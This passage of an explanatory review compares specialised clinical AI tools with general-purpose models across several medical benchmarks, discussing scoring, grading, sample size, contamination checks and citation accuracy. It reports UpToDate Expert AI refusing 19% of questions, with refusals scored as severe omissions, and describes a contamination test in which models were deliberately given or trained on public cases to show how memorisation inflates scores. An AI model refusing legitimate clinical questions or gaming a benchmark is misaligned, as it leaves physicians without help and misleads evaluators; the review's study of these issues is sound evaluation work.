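| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General | 59.9% |
| Glass Health 4.0 | Clinical | 59.0% |
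| GPT-5 | General | 58.3% |

The best clinical tool was only 2.4 points ahead of the best general model, which was ahead of the other clinical tool. The worst models made severe errors in up to 22.2% of cases, and omissions made up 76.6% of errors, much as in July.

LiSA's rise from 62.3% to 86.15% doesn't measure how much the product improved, because the team revised the benchmark in between. The revision also makes it hard to tell why the two groups' scores diverged. The clinical companies may have improved their products faster than the general developers did. The new scoring may suit the clinical tools better, or it may measure a difference that already existed. Running the December systems that still exist through the July scoring would settle this for those systems. Until someone does, the July result is a single finding that the benchmark's first version supports only weakly.

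### Could the scoring explain the lead?

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the grader may count an action as omitted when an answer only implies it. In the anaemia case, a system might write "look for a source of bleeding in the gut". Any primary care physician would take this to mean an endoscopy, but the grader might give half credit or none. Because omissions make up most severe errors, a system that spells everything out has a scoring advantage over one that leaves obvious steps implied.

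Longer answers also cover more of the list. The correction for length applies to recall, and therefore to F1, but not to the count of severe errors. Some of the clinical tools' low error rates could therefore come from fuller checklists, which are still useful to a busy physician, rather than from better medical judgment. But the correction hardly changed the order of the systems, and F1 ranked them almost exactly as their severe-error rates did, so length is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

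The NYU study is a reason for some caution, because its physicians noted far more safety-critical omissions in OpenEvidence's answers than in any general model's, the opposite of the pattern in NOHARM. However, NYU's clinicians asked short questions, while the NOHARM team described a patient and asked for a plan. The NYU team also tested OpenEvidence's website three or four months before the NOHARM tests. OpenEvidence may be more thorough when it gets a whole case, or it may have improved between the tests. Its API may also give more complete answers than its website, and the NOHARM team has some evidence of that.

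### Websites, volunteers and sample cases

In April and May 2026, before the team had API access, it typed the 100 original cases into the websites of several clinical products. Every product later tested through its API had scored lower in the manual test. The team notes that the two tests were run on different dates and that the manual results may underestimate what a product can do now.

Physicians use the website or the app, so the more important possibility for them is that the API rates of 2.9% to 5.4% make the products look somewhat better than they are in everyday use. A company can connect a test API to a slower version of its product that searches more, and it has good reason to do so when researchers are about to publish the scores. Nothing suggests that the four companies broke any rule, and a few weeks of ordinary updates could also explain the difference.

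The four companies also chose to take part, and they had some idea of what to expect because the team had shown each one its manual results. UpToDate Expert AI doesn't appear in the main results, and its maker told Palmer that it evaluates requests for API access carefully. A company that expects a bad score has good reason to decline, so the four volunteers' tools may be better than clinical tools in general.

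UpToDate's absence could matter a good deal. It refused 19 of the 100 questions in the NYU study, and NOHARM treats a refusal as doing nothing, which leads to severe errors in 37% of cases. If UpToDate also refused 19% of NOHARM's cases, and those cases were typical, the refusals alone would produce severe errors in about 7% of all cases (0.19 × 0.37), more than the worst of the four tested tools. UpToDate might refuse fewer questions when given a full case, but it works differently from those four tools, so their result shouldn't be extended to it.

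Some companies agreed to take part only after the team had published sample cases, the scoring rubric and its code to show that the test was fair, so they could have prepared for it. To guard against this, the team relied mainly on a private set of cases, and asked the clinical companies for APIs that would not store the questions. Scores on public and private cases correlated at 0.95.

The team also showed what cheating would look like by giving Gemini 3.5 Flash the public cases in its prompt and fine-tuning MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small medical model, on them. Both then scored nearly perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the tested systems showed this pattern, which is good evidence that none of them had memorised the answers.

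This check would miss a subtler kind of preparation. An engineer could learn from a few sample rubrics that NOHARM rewards explicit lists of tests, doses and follow-up appointments, and could add a line to the product's instructions asking for them. That would raise scores on public and private cases equally. But the engineer would have had less than three weeks to do this, because by Palmer's account the samples came out after the Nature Medicine study of 12 June, and the API tests ended that month. The general models' developers could have read the same rubrics, but they had no reason to change a product with hundreds of millions of users for one medical benchmark.

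The researchers had less to gain from this result than those who ran the other comparisons. None discloses a tie to any of the four clinical companies. Adam Rodman, a senior author, consults for Google DeepMind, whose models were in the group that did worse.

### How far the error rates apply

Experts rated potential harm, so a rate of 2.9% doesn't mean that one patient in 34 would come to severe harm. The physician who asked would still decide what to do, and might think of the missing test without help. The same paper includes a randomised study of 101 physicians who worked on these cases with and without AI. The team describes the rates as indicators for this set of cases, not estimates of real events.

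The cases also come only from outpatients at one academic centre, with mostly non-urgent problems that were puzzling enough for a primary care physician to ask for help. The experts' ratings reflect practice at academic hospitals, where a cautious specialist may call a test essential that a rural doctor would reasonably postpone. The systems could rank differently for hospital inpatients, emergencies or simple questions about a dose.

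Within those limits, NOHARM tests something close to what clinicians most often ask these tools about, namely what to do for a patient.

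## What must a comparison control for before it shows that specialisation helps?

General-purpose models did better than clinical tools in the NYU Langone study, but clinical tools did better in two other studies. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had physicians compare answers to questions from OpenEvidence's users, while Wu and colleagues scored advice on the NOHARM cases. The three studies differ in almost everything that could affect the outcome.

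| | NYU study | Real-POCQi study | NOHARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | General models | Clinical tool | Clinical tools |
| Questions | 500 from MedQA, 500 from HealthBench, 100 from users of the hospital's GPT | 620 from OpenEvidence's users, 187 from HealthBench | 100 Stanford consultations, each with ten variants |
| Graders | 12 physicians for the hospital's questions, three language models for HealthBench | 149 physicians, matched by specialty | Two language models, applying physicians' ratings of possible actions |
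| Scoring | Each answer alone, from 1 to 4 (hospital's questions) | Two answers side by side | Recommended actions checked against a list |
| Access to clinical tools | Websites | API | API |
| Access to general models | API | API | API |
| Clinical tools | OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI | OpenEvidence | LiSA, Doximity Ask, Glass Health, OpenEvidence |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 language models, including GPT-5.5 |
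| Dates of tests | September 2025 to February 2026 | June 2026 | May and June 2026 |
| Funding and ties | Senior author had consulted for Google | OpenEvidence collected the data and paid the raters | University, federal and foundation grants; three lead or senior authors consult for Google or Google DeepMind |

### Which differences could explain the opposite results?

Feng and colleagues suggest several reasons why their result differs from NYU's. Clinicians may ask a GPT system different questions than they ask OpenEvidence. The NYU team used far fewer physicians, did not match them to questions by specialty and had them score each answer separately. Better prompts might also have helped the general models. Feng's team couldn't test these explanations directly because NYU has not released its full set of questions, but the published results provide some evidence about them.

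The origin of the questions can't be the whole explanation, because both teams used HealthBench, and OpenEvidence led on it in Feng's study but trailed badly at NYU. The origin of the questions probably explains part of OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy in Feng's study, since that lead was a little over half as large on HealthBench as on questions from OpenEvidence's own users. The teams drew different samples from HealthBench, and they also used different graders and different versions of OpenEvidence. NYU's HealthBench answers from OpenEvidence dated from September 2025, nine months before Feng's.

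Using language models as judges doesn't seem to be enough to make general models score higher either. When Feng's team had GPT, Gemini and Claude compare the answers, they also mostly ranked OpenEvidence first. But those judges compared whole answers, while NYU's judges checked each answer against HealthBench's written criteria. Feng's team published the answers, so anyone could score those to HealthBench questions against the same criteria. If the general models then scored higher, the scoring method would be a likely reason the two studies disagree.

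Both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the NYU study used a preview version. Physicians at NYU gave it the highest ratings, but physicians in Feng's study preferred OpenEvidence's answers. New general models can't explain that change, so either OpenEvidence improved between February and June or the two studies tested it differently.

One difference in treatment was the use of OpenEvidence's website. Feng's team used the API partly because copying answers from the website can damage their formatting or cut them short. Damaged formatting could have contributed to OpenEvidence's result at NYU, where it did worst on clarity. In NOHARM, every product tested through both an API and its website scored lower through the website, although the tests were on different dates. Sending the same questions through both on the same day would be an easy way to check whether the website lowers scores.

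The number of physicians is a less likely cause. All 12 at NYU ranked the general models above the clinical tools, so adding more physicians like them would be very unlikely to reverse the result. Specialists might have judged NYU's answers differently, but nobody appears to have tested this. The best experiment would apply each team's grading method to both sets of questions. The NYU team could already apply its method to the public Real-POCQi questions, but Feng's team would need access to NYU's private questions.

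### Does the test resemble the intended use?

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities such as anxiety, which they can't observe directly and so infer from a questionnaire. In medical AI, a benchmark score often stands for something like the ability to give good clinical advice.

In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) object to inferring clinical ability from licensing exam questions. They checked popular medical benchmarks against real clinical data and found significant gaps in validity. (Travis Zack, a co-author, was later a contact at OpenEvidence for Feng's study.) The problem goes well beyond medicine. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles from leading machine-learning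 and language-processing conferences and drew up a checklist for designing more valid benchmarks.

The simplest safeguard is to sample questions from the kind of use the claim covers. To test a claim about physicians' everyday questions, researchers would ideally record the questions before physicians decide which tool to use. Neither NYU nor Feng's team did this.

A broad benchmark can show where a system is strong, but its average score may be a poor guide to any one use. In *MedHELM*, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) organised medical work into 121 tasks in five categories, from clinical decision support to administration. The models they tested generally did better at writing clinical notes than at supporting decisions. A hospital that wants help with treatment decisions should therefore look at the score for clinical decision support, not the overall score.

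Zhao and colleagues developed a narrower benchmark, which measures how well systems apply medical evidence to a patient. Every scoring criterion that makes a medical claim links to a passage in a guideline, consensus statement or textbook, so readers can check why an answer lost points, and physicians can find the criteria to review when a guideline changes.

Its results also suggest that the form of a question may affect how systems rank. Rankings on cases that stated the clinical question had a correlation of only 0.19 with rankings on laboratory reports that didn't. With ten systems, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.51 to 0.73, so this is weak evidence that the rankings differ.

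Linking criteria to sources doesn't guarantee that they measure the right thing. On the laboratory reports, the ten systems earned 77% of the points for identifying relevant information but only 16.5% of those for matching it to evidence. Even a correct answer lost the evidence points if it didn't name a source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the prompt asked only for an interpretation of the case. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and defend naming sources as part of evidence-based reasoning. That is reasonable, but it means the low score partly measures whether a system cites sources without being asked.

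The format of the conversation can matter just as much. *How to benchmark medical AI agents* describes the usual benchmark structure as a fixed input, a single response and a reference answer. A system that asks for missing information can do badly in this format. Kucharski describes a study in which researchers made ChatGPT Health choose an option after one message, and it underestimated the severity of 52% of emergencies. When a member of OpenAI's health team reran the test and allowed follow-up questions, ChatGPT asked for more context in over 80% of the apparently concerning cases.

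OpenAI had a stake in that result, but a group at Macquarie University made a similar argument. OpenEvidence's Sackett model is more likely than its default model to ask for clarification, so a test with only one message might penalise Sackett for behaviour that physicians want. However, a follow-up question isn't always a good answer in an emergency.

### Can systems have seen the questions?

Keeping test questions private prevents a model from learning the answers in training, but researchers normally have to send the questions to the company that runs the system they are testing. The NYU team typed its 100 questions, which have never been public, into OpenEvidence and UpToDate and sent them to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The questions were new to the models in February 2026, but their value for testing future versions depends on what those companies store and use.

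Feng's questions were new when the team tested the systems, because physicians had asked them only days earlier. They are now public, so future models may learn them. OpenEvidence's users had already put the original questions to it. The company probably didn't retrain its system within a few days, but it had millions of similar questions to learn from. Feng's team says the platform's win is not very surprising because it was tuned to its users. That tuning benefits those users, but it may not help physicians who ask different things.

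NOHARM compromised by publishing 30% of the cases and keeping 70% private. Outsiders can inspect the public cases, and the team can still use the private ones to detect memorisation. This seems the best of the three arrangements, as long as the team occasionally replaces the private cases.

### Who should grade the answers?

Graders need enough knowledge to notice errors and a clear idea of what to judge. Matching physicians to questions by specialty helps them notice errors, but it doesn't clarify a vague grading criterion. In Feng's study, physicians barely agreed on which answer was easier to verify (weighted kappa 0.09, close to chance). Kappa for the other four aspects ranged from 0.23 to 0.38. Researchers should report agreement for each aspect separately, because a clear lead on one aspect is hard to interpret if physicians understand that aspect differently.

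Language models are much cheaper graders than physicians, but researchers have to check their grades against physicians' first. Feng's team did this with Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree. The four systems form six pairs, and tau is the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Averaged over the five aspects, tau between the physicians and each judge was 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5.

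Combining the three judges didn't help, as the panel's tau was −0.07. Tau is a rather harsh measure with only four systems, because swapping two that are almost tied, as Gemini and Claude were on accuracy, lowers it by a third of a point. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a panel of general models cancels out its members' biases, as the NYU team hoped it would for HealthBench.

Language models grade better when they check specific criteria. Zhao's team required its automated grader, an open-weight OpenAI model, either to do at least as well as the lower quartile of the physicians or to have a confidence interval that included their average. The grader passed, scoring 0.930 for agreement with the majority of three physicians, while individual physicians averaged 0.904 against their colleagues.

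However, the team checked the grader only on answers from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a general model. That doesn't show whether it grades OpenEvidence's answers the same way, since they differ in style and citations. A better check would include answers from every kind of system in the comparison.

### Are the systems competing on equal terms?

Longer answers have more chances to satisfy a grader. Zhao's team measured the effect of length by asking two models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to the same cases. Scores rose by 0.058, on a scale from 0 to 1, for every 1,000 extra characters. After a correction for length, OpenEvidence's score on the laboratory reports fell from 0.447 to 0.424, but it still ranked first. On the other cases, the correction changed a few rankings.

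A length correction like this can remove too much, because a longer answer may contain more useful advice as well as more words. Reporting results with and without the correction is safer, as is asking every system for the same length. Evaluators can also compare systems whose answers are naturally similar in length. In Feng's study, OpenEvidence, Claude and Gemini wrote answers of about the same length, while GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons. OpenEvidence still beat Claude and Gemini on accuracy, which is better evidence against a length effect than its win over GPT-5.5.

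Prompts are harder to equalise. A clinical tool comes with instructions its maker has refined for physicians, while a general model accessed through an API comes with almost none. Adding the same prompt to both doesn't make the test equal, since NOHARM's prompt for complete advice helped the general models and hurt the clinical tools. Wu's team sensibly reported results without the prompt and with two versions of it, one asking for 200 words and one for 500. Researchers could also let each company choose a prompt, using practice questions that don't appear in the test.

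Finally, researchers need to record exactly what they tested. NYU could name a dated version of GPT-5.2, but Feng's team had only a date for OpenEvidence. When a product has no version number, keeping the full answers matters more, because nobody can reproduce them after an update. Running each question several times would also help. Zhao's team submitted each question once, so it could not measure how much a system's answers vary between attempts.

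### How many cases are enough?

Suppose one system makes severe errors in 3% of cases and another in 9%, about the gap between the best clinical tool and the best general model in NOHARM. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) at the usual significance threshold of 0.05. If each system answers its own set of cases, the number needed per system is

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84 × √(*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*))]² / (*b* − *a*)²

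where *a* and *b* are the two error rates and *m* is their average. The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the power. With *a* = 0.03, *b* = 0.09 and *m* = 0.06, this gives

(0.658 + 0.280)² / 0.0036 ≈ 245

Giving both systems the same cases can reduce this number, because some cases are hard for both. Suppose that in every 100 cases, both systems fail on two, the better system alone fails on one and the worse system alone fails on seven. The error rates are still 3% and 9%, but about 172 cases are now enough. If the two systems' failures were unrelated, using the same cases would not reduce the number needed.

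These figures assume independent cases. NOHARM's 1,100 cases overlap, so they provide only about as much information as 150 unrelated ones, slightly too few even for the paired example. ChatGPT Health's 52% is an extreme example of the same problem, since OpenAI's employee said the errors came from only two clinical scenarios, about 85% of them from one. Smaller differences need far more cases, about 1,000 independent ones per system to tell 2.9% from 5.4%, the range of the four clinical tools.

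With enough cases, however, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Researchers should therefore decide in advance how large a difference would matter. Feng's team fixed its analysis beforehand but tested only whether the win difference was zero. The 95% confidence interval for OpenEvidence's accuracy lead was 18.4 to 30.8 points on its users' questions and 3.3 to 25.3 on HealthBench. If the team had required the whole interval to be above 10 points, only the result on users' questions would have passed.

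Showing that two systems are equally good also requires a margin. Wu's team found no significant differences among the four clinical tools, but that doesn't establish that they are equally safe. To show equivalence, the whole confidence interval for the difference (by convention, the 90% interval) has to lie within the margin. If two systems both have a true error rate of 3% and the margin is two percentage points either way, a study needs about 1,250 independent cases per system for an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

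The appropriate margin depends on the decision. A hospital might accept a slightly higher rate of mild errors from a much cheaper tool, but probably not a higher rate of severe ones. Evaluators should choose the margin before seeing the results, because afterwards they could easily pick one that gives the answer they prefer.

### Is it the product or the specialisation?

To show that specialisation makes a product better, researchers have to test the same base model with and without the specialised layer. A physician choosing an app wants to know instead which product gives better advice as sold. A test of that should leave each product's instructions, sources and layout unchanged, even if one product benefits from a better base model.

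None of the three comparisons did this. The NYU team acknowledged in the *Peer Review File* that it could not say definitively why the clinical tools did worse, because the tools' architecture is unknown. Studies of downloadable models often can't isolate the cause either. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* reports that most medical models did no better than several general ones, but warns that the models also differed in generation, scale and overall ability. The result therefore can't show that medical training is ineffective.

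Some researchers have isolated one component at a time. The seven model pairs that Jeong's team tested differed mainly in medical training. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* compares Google's medical model MedGemma with general Gemma 3 models of the same size and reports that MedGemma does only slightly worse on general tasks. This is useful evidence about how medical training affects general ability, but not about a commercial tool that also searches for sources.

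*Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* comes closer to the right design because it compares extra training, retrieval and a combination of the two. But it used simulated scenarios and a training set of only 600 questions with answers. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* tests models without retrieval or other tools, which gives a cleaner measure of the models themselves. The commercial comparisons lack a similar baseline.

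No published study appears to have tested OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI, Doximity Ask or LiSA against its own base model. NOHARM's test of different prompts is a partial substitute, but it can't separate the effect of the clinical tools' sources from that of a different base model.

A full test would need at least four versions of the product. The error rates in this table are invented.

| Version | Severe-error rate |
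|---|---|
| Base model alone | 9% |
| Base model with the company's instructions | 6% |
| Base model with the company's search | 8% |
| Base model with both | 3% |

In this example, adding search lowers the error rate by one point for the bare model but by three for the model with instructions. This could happen if, for example, the instructions have the model check each recommendation against the passages it finds, which is of little use without search. A study that tested only one of these additions would give a misleading estimate of what search contributes.

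Researchers could add a version with the company's instructions and an ordinary web search, to test whether the licensed sources are better than what is freely available. They could also replace the base model with a medically trained version of it. Each comparison needs enough cases of its own, and distinguishing a rate of 6% from one of 3% takes about 750 independent cases per version.

Only the companies can switch these parts of their products on and off, but they could let outside researchers run each version through an API. They wouldn't have to name the base model, as long as they assured the researchers that every version used the same one.

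## Are the clinical tools' answers better sourced and easier to check?

Companies that make clinical AI tools offer references as a main reason to trust the tools' answers. However, *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on AI health misinformation, argues that a list of references often shows only that the sources exist. A physician also needs to know whether a source is good evidence, whether it supports the sentence that cites it, and whether it applies to the patient.

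A source can meet some of these conditions and fail others. Hereditary haemochromatosis makes the body absorb too much iron, and most patients have two copies of a gene variant called C282Y. An Australian study that followed people with two copies found disease from iron overload in 28.4% of the men and 1.2% of the women. Suppose a physician asks about a woman with two copies, and an AI system writes "about 28% of people with this genotype develop disease from iron overload" and cites the study.

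The study is real, and it is good evidence because it followed people over many years. But it doesn't support the sentence, which applies the men's figure to everyone and so overstates the woman's risk more than twentyfold. A physician who checked the abstract for the number would find it and might stop reading there. Even the correct figure for women, 1.2%, might not apply to this patient, because the participants were of northern European descent.

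### Do the sources exist?

OpenEvidence's answers are well sourced. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined all 4,979 citations in the tool's answers to 150 standardised prompts. It confirmed none as fabricated and found attribution errors in three abstracts. Most of the references were recent and came from high-impact journals. The study did not test whether they supported OpenEvidence's claims. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 studies, also reports that the tool avoided fabricated citations, although its accuracy varied in complex cases.

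General models that answer from memory cite sources much less reliably. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* reports that GPT-5 did at least as well as senior trainees on an orthopaedics exam, but fabricated or misrepresented a third of its references, even for some correct answers. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to cite a PubMed ID for every clinical claim. The model gave 577 different IDs, of which 78.9% belonged to papers from unrelated fields and 15.3% to clinically relevant ones. A quick check would not expose these errors, because each ID leads to a real paper.

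Web search largely stops general models from inventing sources too. *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* reports no meaningful invention of sources by Perplexity, a general search assistant tested in March 2025. OpenEvidence's advantage is therefore over general models without search, and a hospital can remove that advantage by turning search on. Users may also have to ask general chatbots for references. In *Trust, truth and transparency*, four of nine general chatbots gave references for their surgical information only when the researchers asked for them.

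Doximity does more to prevent invented references. Its software looks up a cited paper's authors, journal and link in a bibliographic service instead of having the language model write them (Mullie, 2026, *How Doximity Ask Answers Clinical Questions*). This should keep citation details correct, but the model could still misinterpret the paper.

### Do the sources support the answers?

The best-known test of whether cited sources support a model's answers covers only general-purpose models. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) built an automated method called SourceCheckup. GPT-4 wrote 1,200 questions from pages of the Mayo Clinic's website, UpToDate and a Reddit forum, and five systems answered them with sources. GPT-4 then split each answer into statements and checked each statement against every source the answer cited. A statement counted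 as supported if at least one source backed it.

The splitting step turns the haemochromatosis figures, for example, into one statement about men and one about women. This matters because a source can support only part of a sentence. GPT-4's verdicts agreed with the consensus of three physicians 88% of the time.

GPT-4 with Bing search, tested in January 2024, did not invent web addresses, but its sources did not support about 30% of its statements. Nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement, and across all five systems, 50% to 90% did. Everything PR News' *The Citation Accuracy Crisis* reports the same range from the study's April 2025 version in Nature Communications. These figures show how often a physician who followed the links would not have found what the answer claimed. They are not error rates, because an unsupported statement may still be true.

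No study appears to have published comparable figures for a clinical tool. Pharmacotherapy researchers and a librarian at the University of Wisconsin–Madison came closest when they asked OpenEvidence drug questions and checked how it summarised its sources. WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a notice from a Wisconsin health librarians' association, reports that they found inaccuracies but doesn't say how many. Physicians in the study by Feng and colleagues preferred OpenEvidence's sources, but they compared whole answers instead of checking each statement against its source, so that study doesn't provide comparable figures either.

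*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) tests a closely related ability. Its benchmark, SciConBench, turns Cochrane's systematic reviews into questions and compares a system's conclusions with the reviewers'. The team used 268 reviews published after January 2025 so that the models it tested could not have learned them in training. In the table, precision falls when an answer makes a statement that the review contradicts or doesn't support, and recall is the share of the reviewers' conclusions that the answer covers. OpenAI's o3-deep-research is a general system that searches the web repeatedly before it writes.

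| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 0.580 | 0.541 | 0.522 |
| o3-deep-research | 0.628 | 0.483 | 0.508 |
| Google AI Overview | 0.508 | 0.367 | 0.384 |
| Google AI Mode | 0.443 | 0.380 | 0.361 |

OpenEvidence clearly beat Google's two free search products, but its lead over o3-deep-research was only 0.014. The benchmark could reliably detect only differences of about 0.037 or more, so the two were effectively tied. OpenEvidence is much faster, though, and a physician in a hurry would be unlikely to use a deep-research system for every question.

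About half of OpenEvidence's answers (50.8%) contained at least one statement that contradicted the Cochrane review, compared with 56.3% for Google AI Overview. These percentages are probably too high, because a small OpenAI model did the grading and an answer can contain dozens of statements. If the grader wrongly marked 2% of statements as contradictions, it would flag about a third of perfectly accurate 20-statement answers. An answer could also contradict Cochrane while accurately reporting another study it cites. However, false contradictions can't explain why OpenEvidence covered only about half of the reviewers' conclusions.

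Jung and colleagues also read 20 logs from general systems to see where the systems went wrong. In 18, the system misused evidence it had found, for instance by overstating the certainty of "very uncertain" results or by giving an effect size that appeared in none of its sources. Only six involved poor searching or a poor choice of sources. If clinical tools fail in the same way, a better collection of sources will fix only a minority of their errors.

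### What does licensed content add?

General chatbots can typically read only publicly available articles, which make up 30–50% of published studies, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026). They can usually find the abstracts of the rest, so they often have a trial's main result. But they may lack details a physician needs, such as the dosing schedule, the table of side effects or which patients the researchers excluded. OpenEvidence can get these details through its licences with journals such as JAMA and the New England Journal of Medicine.

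The system that Lozano and colleagues built for headache medicine reads only abstracts. The specialists who judged its summaries complained mainly of misread studies, missing concepts and missing key references. A few also named full-text content and up-to-date information as signs that a summary came from a human expert. Access to full text might have helped with some of these faults, but the study did not test this.

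Licences can also make an answer easier to check. Mullie writes that Doximity pays for full-text articles from more than 2,000 journals, which eligible clinicians can request for free. A physician without a university library may gain more from this than from any improvement in the answer. General models tend to cite pages that anyone can open. In the SourceCheckup study, only 3% to 7% of working links led to sites with a paywall. But many led to the Mayo Clinic's website, which only summarises the original evidence.

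Masanneck's study is good evidence that the choice of sources changes answers. It used 130 questions based on guidelines from the American Academy of Neurology. Three versions of Perplexity answered each question four times with access to the whole web and four times with search limited to the academy's site and its journals' site. Two neurologists graded the answers without knowing which system had written them.

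| System, March 2025 | Correct, whole web | Correct, two sites only |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Sonar | 60.4% | 78.1% |
| Perplexity Sonar-Pro | 79.8% | 87.7% |
| Perplexity Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81.2% | 89.0% |
| OpenEvidence | – | 82.5% (own collection) |

Restricting searches to two websites helped the weakest model most. Its answers had half the odds of a higher grade when they cited at least one non-professional source, such as a news site or blog. OpenEvidence never cited such sources, yet two restricted versions of Perplexity scored higher. That comparison was unfair to OpenEvidence, because the restricted versions searched only the two websites that contained the answers. A physician with an ordinary question doesn't know in advance which websites to search.

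SciConBench (Jung et al.) blocked o3-deep-research's access to the most relevant documents, the Cochrane reviews, and to anything published after them. The model's F1 fell from 0.508 to 0.337. A paywall around the only good source could cause a similar drop.

However, neither experiment tested paid content. The neurology academy publishes its guidelines on its website, and anyone can read the abstracts of Cochrane reviews. The same problem affects a comparison reported in Pharmacy Times' *AI and Drug Information* (2026), in which OpenEvidence was 95% accurate on doses of long-acting antipsychotic injections and ChatGPT 40%. Most of the errors concerned missed doses, which the manufacturers' free labels cover. These studies are evidence that searching the right documents helps, and a general model can often do that without a licence.

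Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would compare OpenEvidence with and without its licensed texts on questions answered only in the body of a paywalled article.

### How do EvidenceGrade and PeerCheck work?

OpenEvidence and Doximity have both added a second layer of checking, but they check different things. OpenEvidence launched EvidenceGrade on 10 July 2026 because, it said, AI summaries tend to "gloss over differences" in the quality of their sources (OpenEvidence, 2026). The feature builds on GRADE, the framework that Cochrane and most major guideline groups use to rate evidence.

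Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence* describes how the grading works. The software first checks whether a question is suitable for grading, then scores all the papers it has retrieved for quality, certainty and relevance. A trained model assesses the strength of the study designs, how consistent and precise the results are, and how directly they bear on the question.

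| Grade | Typical evidence |
|---|---|
| A | Randomised trials, rigorous systematic reviews, well-conducted prospective cohorts or current guidelines with strong recommendations |
| B | Suitable studies with notable limitations, such as modest samples |
| C | Narrative reviews, expert opinion, or stronger designs with several serious limitations |
| D | Case reports, laboratory research or reasoning from biological mechanisms |
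| U | No grade possible |

EvidenceGrade could show a physician that a confidently worded paragraph rests on three case reports, but it could not detect the haemochromatosis error. The Australian study is a prospective cohort, so it might well earn an A, which would then appear beside a false sentence. OpenEvidence describes the feature as "Grading the Evidence, Not the Answers", but a busy physician could easily mistake the A for a grade of the answer.

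Trip Database's *From GRADE to AskTrip* (2026) describes a rival search tool that tries to avoid this confusion by giving two scores. One rates the strength of the evidence, and the other rates the answer, including whether it uses the evidence faithfully. This addresses the right problem if the second score is accurate.

EvidenceGrade also depends on what the search finds. *EvidenceGrade vs GRADE*, from iatroX, another competitor, lists limitations that it says OpenEvidence acknowledges. The search may miss studies, especially those with negative results, and several papers about the same patients may look like independent confirmation. A single answer may also combine claims about a drug's benefits and its safety, which a formal GRADE panel would rate separately. One letter grade can't show that the evidence is strong for the benefit but weak for safety.

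Doximity's PeerCheck invites physicians to review AI answers in their own field for accuracy, strength of evidence and possible bias. The cardiologist Topol (2025) announced it in *PeerCheck™* in December 2025, and he and Regina Benjamin, a former US Surgeon General, are its editors-in-chief. Doximity says later users see the reviewers' names and the date of the last review. The company takes responsibility for the published answer, so reviewers don't risk being held liable.

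A haematologist reviewing the haemochromatosis answer would have a good chance of noticing that 28% is the men's figure. Physicians can also notice omissions that checking the cited papers would not reliably reveal. But a reviewer may approve a plausible sentence without opening its source, and a review can become outdated when a guideline changes.

The larger problem is that the reviews don't cover every question. By June 2026, more than 11,000 physicians had contributed over 50,000 reviews, according to Mullie. Doximity directs the programme towards common questions, so one review can help many users. But a question about a particular patient's combination of illnesses and drugs will usually be new, and the physician will get an unreviewed answer. Doximity nevertheless advertises Ask as "built on PeerCheck-validated answers".

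No independent test of EvidenceGrade or PeerCheck appears to exist. Doximity had physicians audit 50 real interactions without knowing their source, and they gave Ask an average score of 4.6 out of 5. That score combines citation accuracy with three other qualities, and Mullie calls the results preliminary. EvidenceGrade would be fairly easy to test, because Cochrane's reviewers have already rated the evidence on thousands of questions. Researchers could hide the Cochrane reviews from OpenEvidence's search, as Jung's team did with general models, and compare its grades with Cochrane's. Testing PeerCheck would require a second group of specialists to review the same answers, including some with deliberate errors.

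### Does the evidence apply to this patient?

Neither feature can fully answer this, because it depends on details that the physician may not have typed in, such as location. In *Promise or Precaution*, 11 clinicians in six countries searched OpenEvidence for ten common conditions and stated where they worked. They rated about 88% of the results as completely or almost entirely accurate, but results for US clinicians matched management guidelines better and had higher overall value. This is weak evidence because the raters were few and were also the study's authors, but it fits the tool's known tendency to assume an American practice.

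In an editorial published with the October 2026 study of OpenEvidence's users, JAMA's editors warned that a citation does not validate an answer, because the system may have misinterpreted the source or the source may not apply to the patient. Jeannot summarises the warning in the commentary *OpenEvidence* and advises doctors to check the cited source whenever an answer guides treatment, especially outside their own field.

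Few physicians could follow that advice for a whole answer. OpenEvidence gave an average of 33 citations per prompt in Lotan's study, and the doctors who helped validate SciConBench's grader needed about six minutes per statement. At that pace, an answer with ten statements would take about an hour to check. A tool could reduce that time by showing the source passage behind each sentence. In the haemochromatosis example, the words "for men" would then appear next to the 28.4%.

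## Do specialised systems win at tasks other than answering physicians' questions?

Much of what a model needs to answer physicians' questions is in public text, which general-purpose models learn from too. Hospitals also want AI to predict which patients will be readmitted and to find disease on scans, and most of the records and images that could train a model for these tasks are private. Some specialised systems have clearly outperformed general-purpose models at such tasks, but several other models with medical training did worse than GPT or Gemini.

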